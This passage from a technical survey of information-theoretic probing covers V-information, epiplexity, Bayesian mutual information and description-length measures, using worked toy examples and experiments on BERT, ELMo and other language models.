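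Replacing the first number in each of encoder A's pairs with 1 if the two numbers differ, and 0 if they match, produces B's pairs. This step raises the linear V-information from 0 bits to 1, so V-information doesn't obey the data-processing inequality. Applying the step again turns B's pairs back into A's and returns the linear V-information to 0. A small network layer could perform the step in either direction. One neuron outputs R₁ − R₂ when that is positive and 0 otherwise, another does the same with R₂ − R₁, and the sum of their outputs is the new first number.

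The proof of the data-processing inequality assumes that anyone who has the input can run the function on it. That assumption fails here. For example, an observer who can only add up weighted numbers can't check whether the two numbers in one of encoder A's pairs match. If V included every predictor that first applies the function and then uses a member of V, the function could not raise V-information. Linear observers meet this condition for linear transformations, because they can get the same result by adjusting their weights. Any gain in linear V-information between the full sets of vectors at two layers must therefore come from the nonlinear parts of the network.

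Unlike mutual information, the result differs between the two encoders. A weighted sum is enough to separate nouns from verbs in B's representations, while an observer of A's must still make a comparison. This difference comes from the encoders, since the sentences and their labels are the same for both. Hewitt and colleagues describe the choice of V as a hypothesis about the form of the relation between a representation and a property. With linear predictors, the hypothesis holds for B and fails for A.

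If V included polynomial probes of degree 2, encoder A would also provide the full bit, so a V-information of zero doesn't mean that the part of speech is missing from the representation. Researchers must therefore justify their choice of V, and critics have questioned whether they can do so without being arbitrary.

The same caution applies when researchers try to recover a layer's input instead of a label. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses restricted decoders to measure how much of each layer's input they can recover from its output, and treats the result as closer to V-information than to Shannon information. A low value can mean that the layer merged different inputs, or that it kept them distinct but encoded them in a way the decoders couldn't invert.

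V-information also does not account for how many examples an observer needs to find the best predictor. Pimentel and Cotterell proved that, under some technical conditions, their Bayesian mutual information approaches V-information as the number of examples grows.

### Limiting running time

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) raise the related concern that a family V limits the predictors but not the computation needed to find the best one, which might take endless training. They instead allow the observer any program that finishes within a time limit. A program can describe a trained network by describing how to train it, and the training time then counts toward the limit.

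Let X be a string of n bits, such as a dataset. A program P qualifies if, within a time limit τ, it can both generate such strings and compute the probability P(x) of any given one. The best program P* is the one with the lowest total

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with the program's probabilities. Finzi and colleagues give the two parts of the lowest total separate names:

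- **Epiplexity**, S_τ(X) = |P*|, is the length of the best program. It measures the structure that the observer can find in the data.
- **Time-bounded entropy**, H_τ(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], measures what still looks random to the observer.

For n fair coin flips, the best program is a very short one that gives all strings the same probability, so the epiplexity is a small constant and the time-bounded entropy is about n bits. For a string that alternates between 0 and 1, both are small.

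A pseudorandom generator shows how a deterministic function can raise time-bounded entropy. It stretches a random seed of k bits into n bits that no fast program can reliably distinguish from coin flips. With a seed of 256 bits and an output of a million, the output has at most 256 bits of Shannon entropy, because the seed determines everything. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for observers limited to polynomial time, the time-bounded entropy rises by more than

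n − k − nε − c,

where c is a constant and ε is the best advantage that any fast program has in telling the output from coin flips. With a negligible ε, the rise in this example is almost a million bits. The proof assumes that such generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

The generator is a short, fast program, but it doesn't qualify as a description of its own output because it can only produce strings, not compute their probabilities. That would require finding which seeds lead to a given string, and no fast method can do this. The best qualifying program treats the output as coin flips, so the epiplexity stays almost constant.

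A deterministic function can also increase epiplexity, though the proven increase is small. If secure one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some strings grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of their length. The proof starts with random bits and appends the output of a pseudorandom function with a fixed key. The random bits have almost no epiplexity, so the increase must come from the function.

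Applying a reversible function can raise the total of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy by at most the length of a program that undoes the function, plus a constant, if the observer also gets enough extra time to run that program. In the proof by Pimentel and colleagues, any inverse guarantees that the function leaves the amount of information unchanged, but for an observer with limited computing power, an inverse that is too long or too slow doesn't guarantee this.

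### A test with cellular automata

Finzi and colleagues tested these ideas on elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells, with values of 0 or 1, that all change at once. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, so a rule for updating them is a list of eight outputs, and there are 256 possible rules.

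They let rows of 64 cells evolve for 48 steps, then trained transformers of various sizes to predict the final row from the initial one. The data to describe were the final rows, which totalled 100 million tokens. Under each rule, the initial row determines the final one, so the final row's Shannon entropy given the initial row is zero.

To estimate epiplexity, they trained a second network on samples from the first and added up the KL divergence between the two networks' predictions over all training steps. The sum stays small if the first network learns nothing or if the second quickly learns all there is to learn. The table shows the results for three rules.

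| Rule | A cell's next value | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour's value | Falls quickly and levels off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Doesn't fall | High | Low |
| 54 | Its own value, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

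Under rule 15, the pattern moves one cell to the right at each step and swaps 0s with 1s. After 48 steps it has moved 48 cells and the swaps have cancelled out, so a network can learn the result easily. Rules 30 and 54 are almost as simple to state, but the networks could predict nothing about the result of 48 steps of rule 30. Rule 54 produces patterns that move and collide in partly regular ways, and the networks kept learning more about them as training continued.

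The number of steps matters as well as the rule. In a separate experiment with rows of 32 cells and only four steps of rule 30, a transformer that saw the whole initial row learned to predict the result almost perfectly. The values in the table are estimates for the transformers and training methods that Finzi and colleagues tried, so a better program could lower the total.

Finzi and colleagues designed this work for training data, not for probes. They want to know which datasets teach a model structure that it can reuse, so they look for data with high epiplexity. They also define a conditional version for predicting a label from an input. Someone could apply it to a property and a representation, but a high value would instead mean that the probe had to learn a lot to predict the property. Finzi and colleagues contrast their aim with that of a 2020 measure by Whitney and colleagues, which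 rates a representation as better when a predictor accumulates less loss while learning a task from it.

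## Bayesian mutual information for an observer with limited data

V-information limits what an observer can compute, but the observer still knows the true distribution and can always find the best predictor in V. A probe has to learn its predictor from labelled examples, and with few examples it may learn a bad one. Pimentel and Cotterell replaced the ideal observer with an agent that starts with a prior and learns from N labelled examples. They defined Bayesian mutual information as the information this agent gets from a representation.

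### An agent that learns

The agent has a family of predictors, one for each setting of some parameters θ. For a probe, θ is the list of weights. The agent also has a prior p(θ), which gives the plausibility of each setting before it sees any data. After it sees a set d of labelled examples, Bayes' rule gives the posterior

p(θ|d) ∝ p(θ) · Π q(tₙ|rₙ,θ),

where the product runs over the examples. To make a prediction, the agent averages over all settings and weights each by its posterior probability:

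q(t|r,d) = ∫ q(t|r,θ) p(θ|d) dθ.

The average has a simple form when the agent only counts labels. If there are K possible labels and the agent initially finds every distribution over them equally plausible, then

q(t|d) = (number of examples with label t + 1) / (N + K).

With two labels and a single noun example, the agent gives "noun" a probability of 2/3. One example doesn't make it certain.

The agent's surprise at a label is −log₂ of the probability it gave to that label. Bayesian entropy is the average surprise, with the average taken over the true distribution p:

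H_θ(T|d) = −Σ p(t) log₂ q(t|d),
H_θ(T|R,d) = −Σ p(t,r) log₂ q(t|r,d).

Bayesian mutual information is the difference:

I_θ(R→T|d) = H_θ(T|d) − H_θ(T|R,d).

Each Bayesian entropy is a cross-entropy, so it equals the true entropy plus an excess loss. Let D_T be the agent's excess loss without the representation and D_R its excess loss with it. Then

I_θ(R→T|d) = I(T;R) + D_T − D_R.

D_T doesn't depend on the network, so layers that preserve the sentence can differ only in D_R. With V-information, the excess loss came only from the limits of the family, but here it also comes from what the agent has not yet learned.

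Anyone who has the agent's predictions and some fresh labelled data can easily estimate the measure, because the agent's average surprise on those data is an estimate of the Bayesian entropy.

### When information hurts

An older measure of an agent's information uses the agent's beliefs both to calculate surprise and to average it. Some cognitive scientists have used this purely subjective measure. Pimentel and Cotterell quote two of them, Gallistel and King, who found its subjectivity "deeply unsettling". The calculation ignores what is true, so an agent with false beliefs can gain information from something irrelevant.

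A small example shows the difference. X and Y are two fair coins, tossed independently. The agent correctly believes that X is fair, but wrongly believes that X will match Y with probability 2/3. The table compares three measures of the information that Y provides about X.

| Measure | Uncertainty about X without Y | Uncertainty about X given Y | Information, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1 | 1 | 0 |
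| Subjective measure | 1 | 0.918 | 0.082 |
| Bayesian mutual information | 1 | 1.085 | −0.085 |

The subjective measure is positive because the agent feels more certain after seeing Y, but X matches Y only half the time. The agent's surprise is 0.585 bits when the coins match and 1.585 bits when they don't. The true average is 1.085 bits, so the agent would have done better to ignore Y.

Mutual information and V-information can't be negative, because both assume an observer who knows the true distribution and would ignore a useless variable. An agent with limited data may not know yet that a variable Y is useless, so Bayesian mutual information can be negative.

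Data can correct the mistake. The agent's probabilities are the same as if it had counted the hunch as one imagined toss. After 98 real tosses of X, half of them heads, the probability of a match drops to 51/101, and the Bayesian mutual information is within 0.0001 bits of zero.

### Learning from the four sentences

In the four-sentence language, the sentence provides 1 bit about whether "love" is a noun or a verb. This example shows how Bayesian mutual information grows as an agent learns. Suppose an agent has seen one noun sentence and one verb sentence, both labeled. Without a representation, it gives each label a probability of 1/2, so its Bayesian entropy is 1 bit.

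One possible agent keeps a separate smoothed count for each sentence. For each of the two sentences it has seen, it gives the right label a probability of 2/3 and loses 0.585 bits. It has no counts for the other two, so it loses 1 bit on each. The average loss is 0.79 bits, so the sentence provides about 0.21 bits of Bayesian mutual information.

Another agent receives the vectors from encoder B, whose first number is 0 for nouns and 1 for verbs. It keeps one count for each value of that number, and its two examples cover both values. It assigns the right label a probability of 2/3 for all four sentences, including the two it has never seen, and gets about 0.42 bits.

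Encoder A makes the second agent worse off. A's first number alone is unrelated to the part of speech. If the two training sentences have different first numbers, the agent concludes that the first number predicts the label. It is then right about two sentences and wrong about the other two, and gets −0.085 bits, as in the coin example. If the two training sentences share a first number, the agent learns nothing and gets 0 bits.

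The table gives the Bayesian mutual information in bits for larger numbers of examples, spread evenly over the sentences.

| Examples | Counts for each sentence | Counts for the first number, encoder B | Counts for the first number, encoder A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0 or −0.085 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0 |

The agent that counts sentences needs twice as many evenly spread examples as the one that counts encoder B's first number, because it has four counts to fill instead of two. The sentence-counting agent does equally well with either encoder, because it uses the vectors only to identify the sentences. In a real language nearly every sentence is new, so such an agent would gain almost no information.

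### Why processing can help

Turning encoder A's pairs into encoder B's is reversible, but it raises what the second agent can learn from 0 bits to 1. Bayesian mutual information therefore doesn't obey the data-processing inequality. Pimentel and Cotterell proved this with a different example.

Let Y be a count, such as the number of emails that arrive in an hour, which follows a Poisson distribution with mean m. Let Z = Y − m be the difference from the mean. The label X is 1 with probability

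1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

so it is usually 1 in a busy hour and 0 in a quiet one. The agent knows all of this except the value of m. Subtracting m is reversible, which means that Y and Z have the same mutual information with X.

Suppose that m is 2, but the agent finds 2 and 6 equally plausible and has no examples yet. In an hour with 4 emails, Z is 2 and the true probability that X = 1 is 0.88. An agent that receives Z can calculate this directly, and its expected loss is 0.53 bits. An agent that receives Y has to average. If the mean were 2 the probability would be 0.88, and if it were 6 the probability would be 0.12, so the agent predicts 0.5 and loses 1 bit. (By the definition, the agent revises its beliefs about m only from its labelled examples, and not from the new count itself.)

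In general, the agent with Z has the true conditional entropy H(X|Z), which equals H(X|Y). The agent with Y can't do better than that, and does worse unless its uncertainty about m makes no difference to its predictions. The blogger lydianottingham objects that the function gives the agent the number it was supposed not to know.

Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, studied a case in which the useful function can come from unlabelled data. Their data are vectors with k entries from two equally common classes. Each class is a round Gaussian cloud, and the two centres lie on opposite sides of the origin. The classifier estimates each centre by averaging n labelled examples and assigns a new vector to the class with the nearer estimated centre. With unlimited labelled examples, it becomes the best possible classifier.

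The processing step projects the vectors onto fewer dimensions while keeping the full distance between the centres. It discards only noise that is unrelated to the class, so the mutual information stays the same. If each centre is m standard deviations from the origin, the classifier's error rate is approximately

Q( m / √(1 + (1 + k/2m²)/n + k/(4m²n²)) ),

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. For any finite n, a smaller k lowers this error. The table gives the result for m = 2.

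| Labelled examples per class | Error with 1,000 dimensions | Error with 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Unlimited | 2.3% | 2.3% |

The ideal observer gains nothing from the projection, and the learner benefits less as it sees more examples. Turgeman and Tirer also prove that a suitable projection can be learned to any desired accuracy from enough unlabelled vectors. Their proof covers only this simple model, but the setup resembles probing a language model, which learns from unlabelled text and then provides vectors to a probe trained on few labels.

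### Symmetry, an upper bound and two limits

Mutual information is symmetric: R provides as much information about T as T does about R. Pimentel and Cotterell prove that Bayesian mutual information is symmetric for every true distribution if and only if the agent's beliefs obey Bayes' rule, so that

q(t|r) / q(t) = q(r|t) / q(r).

The "only if" part follows from considering worlds in which T always equals t₀ and R always equals r₀. In such a world, the information from R to T is log₂ of the left side for those values, and the information from T to R is log₂ of the right side. If the two amounts are equal in every such world, the rule holds for every pair of values.

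The agent with the coins could violate the rule. If it expects X to match Y with probability 2/3 but thinks X reveals nothing about Y, then Y provides −0.085 bits about X and X provides 0 bits about Y. The issue doesn't usually arise in probing experiments, because a probe predicts in only one direction.

Bayesian mutual information also can't exceed I(T;R), provided that the agent's prediction without the representation is good enough. More exactly, its excess loss D_T must be no larger than the excess loss of the prediction obtained by averaging q(t|r,d) over the true distribution of R. The proof starts from

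I(T;R) − I_θ(R→T|d) = D_R − D_T.

The log sum inequality implies that averaging predictions in this way can't increase their excess loss. D_R is therefore at least as large as the excess loss of the averaged prediction, which by assumption is at least as large as D_T, so D_R − D_T can't be negative.

The assumption is necessary. Suppose that "love" is a noun half the time, but an agent without the representation gives "noun" a probability of 99%. Its average loss is 3.33 bits. If the same agent predicts perfectly once it has the representation, its Bayesian mutual information is 3.33 bits, although the mutual information is only 1 bit. The extra 2.33 bits come from correcting the agent's mistaken belief.

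Researchers in computer security found the same effect when they measured how much an attacker learns about a password from a program's behaviour. *Refining a Quantitative Information Flow Metric* (2012) discusses a case with three possible passwords, where the attacker starts with a belief further from the truth than a uniform guess. The measured flow of information then exceeds the size of the password, a result the paper finds sound but puzzling.

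The assumption is usually safe for probes, because a property such as part of speech has few values and an agent can estimate their overall frequencies well by counting. Pimentel and Cotterell acknowledge that the assumption may not always hold.

Two more theorems describe what happens as N grows. If some parameter setting with positive prior probability matches the true distribution, Bayesian mutual information converges to I(T;R). If none does, it converges to V-information, where V is the set of predictors that the prior allows. The four-sentence language has an example of each. An agent that counts encoder B's first number can represent the true distribution, so its Bayesian mutual information approaches 1 bit. With encoder A, the agent can't represent the true distribution, and its Bayesian mutual information stays at 0 bits, which is the V-information for predictors that use only the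 first number.

Both theorems have technical conditions. When there are finitely many settings and one of them is true, positive prior probability is enough. For continuous parameters, the prior must be smooth and positive near the true setting, and the second theorem also requires a single best setting. A neural network doesn't have one, because swapping two hidden units changes the list of weights but not the predictions. Its predictions may still converge, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

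With unlimited data and a flexible enough probe, the data-processing argument applies again. Pimentel and Cotterell therefore define ease of extraction as how fast the Bayesian mutual information rises as the amount of data grows. They prefer this to definitions based on the probe's size or complexity.

### The experiments of 2021

Pimentel and Cotterell tested the idea on part-of-speech and dependency labels in Basque, English, Marathi and Turkish. In English they compared the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. For the other languages they report results for multilingual BERT. The baselines were fastText and a fixed random vector for each word.

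For each task they ran 50 experiments, with training sets that grew from a single example to the whole collection of labelled text in that language. In each experiment they chose a probe design at random, with zero (a linear probe), one or two hidden layers, 32 to 1,024 units per layer and varying dropout. They trained that design on every type of vector.

The agent's prior on the probe's weights was a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 10. The agent used smoothed label counts for predictions without a representation. Both kinds of prediction were uniform before training, so every curve started at zero.

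Random vectors at first provided much less information about part of speech than fastText vectors did, but the gap slowly narrowed, most clearly in English. This fits the theory, because both kinds of vector identify only the word and so have the same mutual information with its part of speech.

ALBERT's vectors provided more information than BERT's or RoBERTa's in English. In the other three languages, multilingual BERT did about as well as fastText. The curves for part of speech had almost levelled off in English, Basque and Turkish once all the data had been used, while those for dependency labels were still rising.

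With very few examples, the three language models' vectors gave negative values for English dependency labels, meaning that a probe given the vectors predicted worse than one that only counted labels. The values for fastText stayed positive. Pimentel and Cotterell attribute the difference to the high dimension of the language models' vectors, which makes it easy for a probe with a weak prior to fit a few examples by accident.

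They also used the results to question *Pareto Probing*'s call for harder tasks. That paper had found little difference between representations on part of speech, but the learning curves showed that this task is already hard when labels are scarce.

By definition, a Bayesian agent averages over all settings of its parameters, but there is no formula for that average when the predictor is a neural network. In their experiments, Pimentel and Cotterell instead used the single most probable setting, which they found by ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. The curves are therefore close to ordinary learning curves for probes, measured in bits and compared with label counts.

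Predictions from a single best setting are often overconfident. Suppose every probability of "noun" is equally plausible beforehand, and an agent sees one noun. Averaging over the possible values gives "noun" a probability of 2/3, but the single most probable value is 1. If the next word were a verb, an agent that averages would have a loss of 1.58 bits, while one that used the most probable value would have an infinite loss. Some of the negative values for dependency labels may therefore come from the approximation, though the coin example shows that a proper Bayesian agent can have them too.

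### Description length

Another way to account for limited data is to add up a probe's losses as it learns. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice has the representations and their labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next one. The total length of the message is

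L = −Σ log₂ q(tₙ|rₙ,dₙ₋₁),

where dₙ₋₁ contains the first n − 1 examples. If the probe is a Bayesian agent, each term is the agent's surprise at a new label, and the expected length is a sum of Bayesian entropies. Subtracting it from the length of a message encoded without the representations gives the sum of the Bayesian mutual information over all stages of training. One measure is the height of the learning curve at N examples, and the other is the area under the curve up to N.

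Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo, using the part-of-speech labels and the random word labels from Hewitt and Liang's control task. They retrained the probe ten times, each time on a larger share of the data, rather than after every label. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Message length, real labels | Message length, random labels |
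|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First context layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Second context layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

On the first context layer, accuracy on the real and random labels differed by less than 6 points, but the random labels took more than five times as many bits to encode. The probe could learn both, but it needed many more examples for the random labels.

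Voita and Titov also computed the description length in a second way, in which Alice sends a compressed description of the probe's weights and then the labels. She describes each weight only as precisely as the task requires. On the first context layer, this method gave 85 kilobits for the real labels and 470 for the random ones, similar to the results of the first method. They conclude that the same regularity in the data explains both why few examples are needed and why a simple probe is enough.

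The message length keeps growing as data accumulate. If the representation leaves some uncertainty about the label, each new label adds at least H(T|R) bits on average. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) therefore subtract this minimum. The remainder is the surplus description length, the total excess loss over an endless stream of examples. They describe it as bounded, but Pimentel and Cotterell argue that it also goes to infinity when the agent's parameters are continuous.

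The four-sentence language supports Pimentel and Cotterell. The part of speech is certain given the sentence, so the unavoidable cost is zero and the whole message is surplus. Consider the agent that counts encoder B's first number. After k examples with a given first number, its loss on the next is log₂((k + 2)/(k + 1)). These losses add up to log₂(n + 1) after n such examples, so N evenly spread examples cost

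2 log₂(N/2 + 1) bits.

For the agent that counts sentences, the total is 4 log₂(N/4 + 1). After 8 examples the two totals are 4.6 and 6.3 bits, and after 200 they are 13.3 and 22.7. Both grow forever, although the loss per example goes to zero. Pimentel and Cotterell explain the growth by showing that, for an agent with consistent beliefs that include the truth, the surplus equals the information that the data provide about the parameters. This information keeps growing because specifying a continuous parameter more precisely takes more bits.

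Whitney and colleagues also define a version that stays finite in such cases. The researcher chooses a loss ε that counts as solving the task, and the total includes only losses above ε. A simpler measure, ε sample complexity, is the number of examples needed to reach that loss. With ε = 0.1 bits, the agent that counts encoder B's first number needs 26 evenly spread examples, and the one that counts sentences needs 52.

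They prefer these measures because a ranking at a fixed N can reverse as N grows. Suppose an input is a string of 20 random bits, and its label is 1 if the number of 1s in certain hidden positions is odd. Compare two representations, the input itself and a copy of the label that is wrong 10% of the time. An agent that starts out considering every set of positions equally likely can work out the label of a new string from the input only if that string is a combination of earlier ones. After k linearly independent examples, it therefore gets 2ᵏ⁻²⁰ bits from the input, which is about 0.001 bits after 10 examples, 0.5 after 19 and 1 after 20. The noisy copy provides at most about 0.53 bits, which the agent gets as soon as it has learned to rely on the copy.

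The ranking of ELMo's representations also changed with the amount of training data. With 461 examples, the probe's loss was 0.75 on the word vectors and 0.87 on the second context layer. With 474,838 examples, the losses were 0.17 and 0.09. Bayesian mutual information would therefore be higher for the word vectors with the small training set and higher for the second context layer with the large one. To reach a loss of 0.1, the probe needed 237,967 examples on the first context layer and all 474,838 on the second, and it never reached that loss on the word vectors. These results depend on the target loss that Whitney and colleagues chose, just as the other results depend on the number of examples.

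Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that surplus description length requires effectively unlimited data and knowledge of the best attainable loss. They instead subtract N times the trained model's loss on test data from the description length, since that loss is measurable. Completely random labels then give a value near zero, because nothing the model learns from them helps with new examples. They developed the measure to distinguish fine-tuning that brings out an ability a model already has from fine-tuning that teaches a new one, so its use for probes is untested.

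In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) use the model evidence, which is the probability that a probe's prior and a representation together assign to all the labels in a dataset. By the chain rule of probability, −log₂ of the evidence is the message length for a Bayesian agent. They choose the probe with the highest evidence for each representation, so no fixed probe design favours one representation over another.

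Across 28 tasks, random vectors never did better than pretrained ones. FastText did better than BERT on verb tense, and on every word-level property tested in Turkish. BERT did better on dependency labels in all six languages. The best probe for a pretrained representation of a word usually had at least one hidden layer.

Immer and colleagues include a baseline that gives every data point its own random vector, and they consider it obvious that such vectors encode nothing. That is true if the vector is drawn afresh each time. If the same sentence always gets the same vector, the mapping is injective and the vector has all the sentence's mutual information with the property. The agent can't tell these two cases apart on sentences it hasn't seen, and Bayesian mutual information doesn't help it in either case.

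### How many examples current probes need

Researchers now use probes to monitor language models for rare behaviour, so the number of labelled examples is a practical concern. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to recognise spam emails from as few as one to ten spam examples. On average, adding many ordinary emails worked better than using equal numbers of spam and ordinary emails.

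Tyagi and Heimersheim repeated the test on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Probes on the larger models often needed fewer spam examples, though the trend wasn't perfectly regular. Mutual information can't explain this trend if all the models preserve the same emails. However, they kept only emails that the model itself could classify, so the test sets may have differed between models.

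In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) measured learning curves for probes that detect whether a conversation involves high stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Checkervarty trained the probes on 10 to 590 examples written by other language models. Each probe's score was the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

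In Gemma 3 27B, the median number of examples a probe needed to reach half of its total improvement was 22 for high stakes, 22 for harm and 164 for following instructions. Within any single kind of conversation, probes for all three properties needed only 7 to 11. Following instructions took more examples overall because a probe trained on one way of failing to follow them did poorly on the others, while a probe trained on one kind of high-stakes situation recognised nearly all the others.

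Checkervarty also compared four probed models. The property and the kind of conversation together explained 42–45% of the variation in how many examples a probe needed to achieve half of its improvement. The choice of probed model, the model that wrote the examples and the prompt together explained less than 10%. How quickly a probe learns may therefore reveal more about the property than about the network, although smaller models gave lower final scores.

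## Objections to measuring information relative to an observer

Mutual information can't increase when a network processes its input, but V-information and Bayesian mutual information can. In a blog post about these results, lydianottingham says the added information enters through the choice of processing function.

### Information that comes with the function

The post's main objection is to the example that Pimentel and Cotterell used to show that processing can help, in which a function subtracts the true mean from a count of emails. The agent doesn't know the mean, so whoever supplies the function also supplies the mean. The post makes a similar objection about BERT. BERT's function comes from training on a great deal of text, almost certainly far more than researchers later apply it to, but only the later data appear in the equations.

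A short derivation shows when the objection applies. Suppose an agent knows a one-to-one function f, has unlimited computing power, and has one consistent set of beliefs about the input Y and the property T. For this agent, learning the value of f(Y) is the same as learning the value of Y, because only one input gives that output. So its prediction is the same in both cases:

q(t | f(Y) = f(y), d) = q(t | Y = y, d).

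The labelled examples d also teach the agent the same thing whether they contain y or f(y). Its Bayesian entropy is therefore equal in the two cases, and its prediction without either variable doesn't involve f at all, so

I_θ(f(Y)→T|d) = I_θ(Y→T|d).

The Bayesian mutual information can therefore increase only if the agent doesn't know f, can't do the computation, or doesn't believe that y and f(y) are two descriptions of the same thing.

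In the email example, the agent doesn't know f, because it finds two possible means equally plausible. An agent that knew the mean could do the subtraction itself, so it would predict equally well from the raw count and the processed one.

The function removes the agent's initial uncertainty about the mean, which is 1 bit, and it can't reduce the agent's total loss by more than that. The agent starts by giving the true mean a probability of 1/2. If it learns from each label as it arrives, it gives any sequence of labels at least half the probability that an agent knowing the mean would give. Its total loss is therefore at most 1 bit higher than that agent's, however many hours pass.

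In the decryption example, the observer lacks computing power. The post argues that someone who tries every key would need to know the language to recognise the plaintext, and would need to know how to carry out the search. This is less convincing, because an observer with the public key can encrypt candidate messages until one matches the ciphertext, without knowing the language. Knowing how to search is part of the observer's computational ability, which V-information is meant to limit.

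Encoders A and B from the four-sentence language illustrate restricted beliefs. An agent that counts only the first number can't represent the possibility that the label depends on whether the two numbers match, so converting A's pairs into B's helps it. Finding that conversion requires no data, so the post's claim that every processing function must be learned is too strong. Ordinary probes also have restricted beliefs. Pimentel and Cotterell gave the probe's weights the same prior for every type of vector, although an agent that knew how one type was computed from another would adjust its prior accordingly.

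The objection is right about BERT. A probe that learns parts of speech from a thousand labelled words, represented as BERT vectors, also benefits from all the text BERT was trained on. Anyone measuring how much data it takes to learn parts of speech from scratch has to count that text. But researchers who probe a network usually want to know what training added to the function it computes, so the text's contribution is what they need to measure. They can estimate it by comparing the network with an untrained one of the same design.

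### Rankings that depend on the observer

V-information depends on the family V, and Bayesian mutual information depends on the prior and the number of examples. For instance, the ranking of ELMo's layers changed as the training set grew. Changing the family can also reverse a ranking.

The linear observer gets 0 bits about the part of speech of "love" from encoder A and 1 bit from encoder B. Another observer can only check whether the two numbers in a pair match. It gives "noun" one probability if they match and another if they differ. In encoder A, the numbers match for both nouns and differ for both verbs, so this observer gets 1 bit. In encoder B, they match for one noun and one verb, so it gets 0 bits.

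| Observer | V-information from encoder A, in bits | V-information from encoder B, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs and adds the two numbers | 0 | 1 |
| Checks whether the two numbers match | 1 | 0 |
| Uses any function of the two numbers | 1 | 1 |

The same reversal happens with limited data. An agent that counts labels separately for matching and differing pairs gets the same results as the earlier agent that counted the first number, but with the encoders swapped.

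Encoder B is therefore better for a linear observer, but not for every observer. Xu and colleagues regard V-information's explicit assumptions as "a feature instead of a bug". More generally, *Position* (2026) recommends that researchers who study the inside of networks state their assumptions. One assumption it lists for probing is that the relevant representation is concentrated in individual neurons or small subspaces. Stating the assumptions lets readers judge a result but doesn't settle which observer to use. Pimentel and Cotterell wrote that studying only linearly encoded information "seems arbitrary", and a critic could say the same of their prior.

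### The network's next component as the observer

*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposed a less arbitrary way to choose V. To estimate how much information a network component could extract from the vectors it receives, researchers should use a probe with the same architecture as that component. V then contains every function the component could compute with some setting of its weights. If the component is a linear final layer, the probe is linear, as Alain and Bengio recommended. If the component is flexible enough to compute any function, V-information equals mutual information.

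The ranking of the two encoders would depend on the next component of the network. Encoder B would rank higher if that component were a linear classifier, but the encoders would tie if it were a classifier with a hidden layer, which can compare the two numbers.

Pimentel and colleagues applied the principle to syntax and to attention heads, the only components of a transformer that have access to several words at once. A head has two matrices, K and Q, and computes a score for each pair of words i and j from their vectors:

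α_ij = (K r_i) · (Q r_j).

It then turns the scores for each word i into positive weights w_ij that add up to 1. The probe does the same calculation with new matrices, which the researchers train to predict a sentence's dependency tree. This tree links every word to the word on which it grammatically depends, except for one word that links to an artificial root. The probe gives a tree the probability

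q(tree | R) = (product of w_ij over the links in the tree) / (sum of such products over all possible trees).

A two-word sentence has only two possible trees. If their products are 0.6 and 0.2, the probe gives the first tree a probability of 0.75, and its loss is 0.42 bits if that tree is correct. Longer sentences have too many trees to list, but the matrix-tree theorem gives the sum of their products without listing them.

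The researchers used sentences with hand-annotated trees in Basque, English, Tamil and Turkish. They estimated that an English sentence has 31.2 bits of mutual information with its tree. They used this estimate for every model, based on the data-processing argument. The table gives the best layer of each model in English.

| Model | Best layer | V-information for an attention head, in bits | Share of the mutual information |
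|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |

An attention head could therefore recover most of the tree from the vectors it receives. The probe couldn't do this with an untrained transformer with BERT's architecture. If both networks keep every sentence distinct, their mutual information with the tree is the same, so this difference comes from how training arranged the vectors. The pattern was similar in the other languages, although Turkish sentences had only about 15 bits of information about their trees, probably because they were shorter.

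Pimentel and colleagues also tried a more restricted probe in which K and Q were the same matrix, as in some earlier work on syntax. It recovered at most 23 bits in English, 5 bits less than the full attention head. A researcher who used only this probe would have underestimated what BERT's heads could extract.

The principle allows more than one observer. An attention head is a component of the network, but so are all the layers after a given one, taken together. Choi and colleagues, for example, used all the remaining layers of a speech model as a probe. The principle also specifies only the component's form, and its actual weights may compute something else.

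Pimentel and colleagues checked this by putting the attention weights from BERT's own heads into the same formula. None of the heads produced weights that closely resembled syntax trees. Several heads may each handle a part of the tree, or BERT may not use its syntactic information in this way.

### Whether the network uses the property

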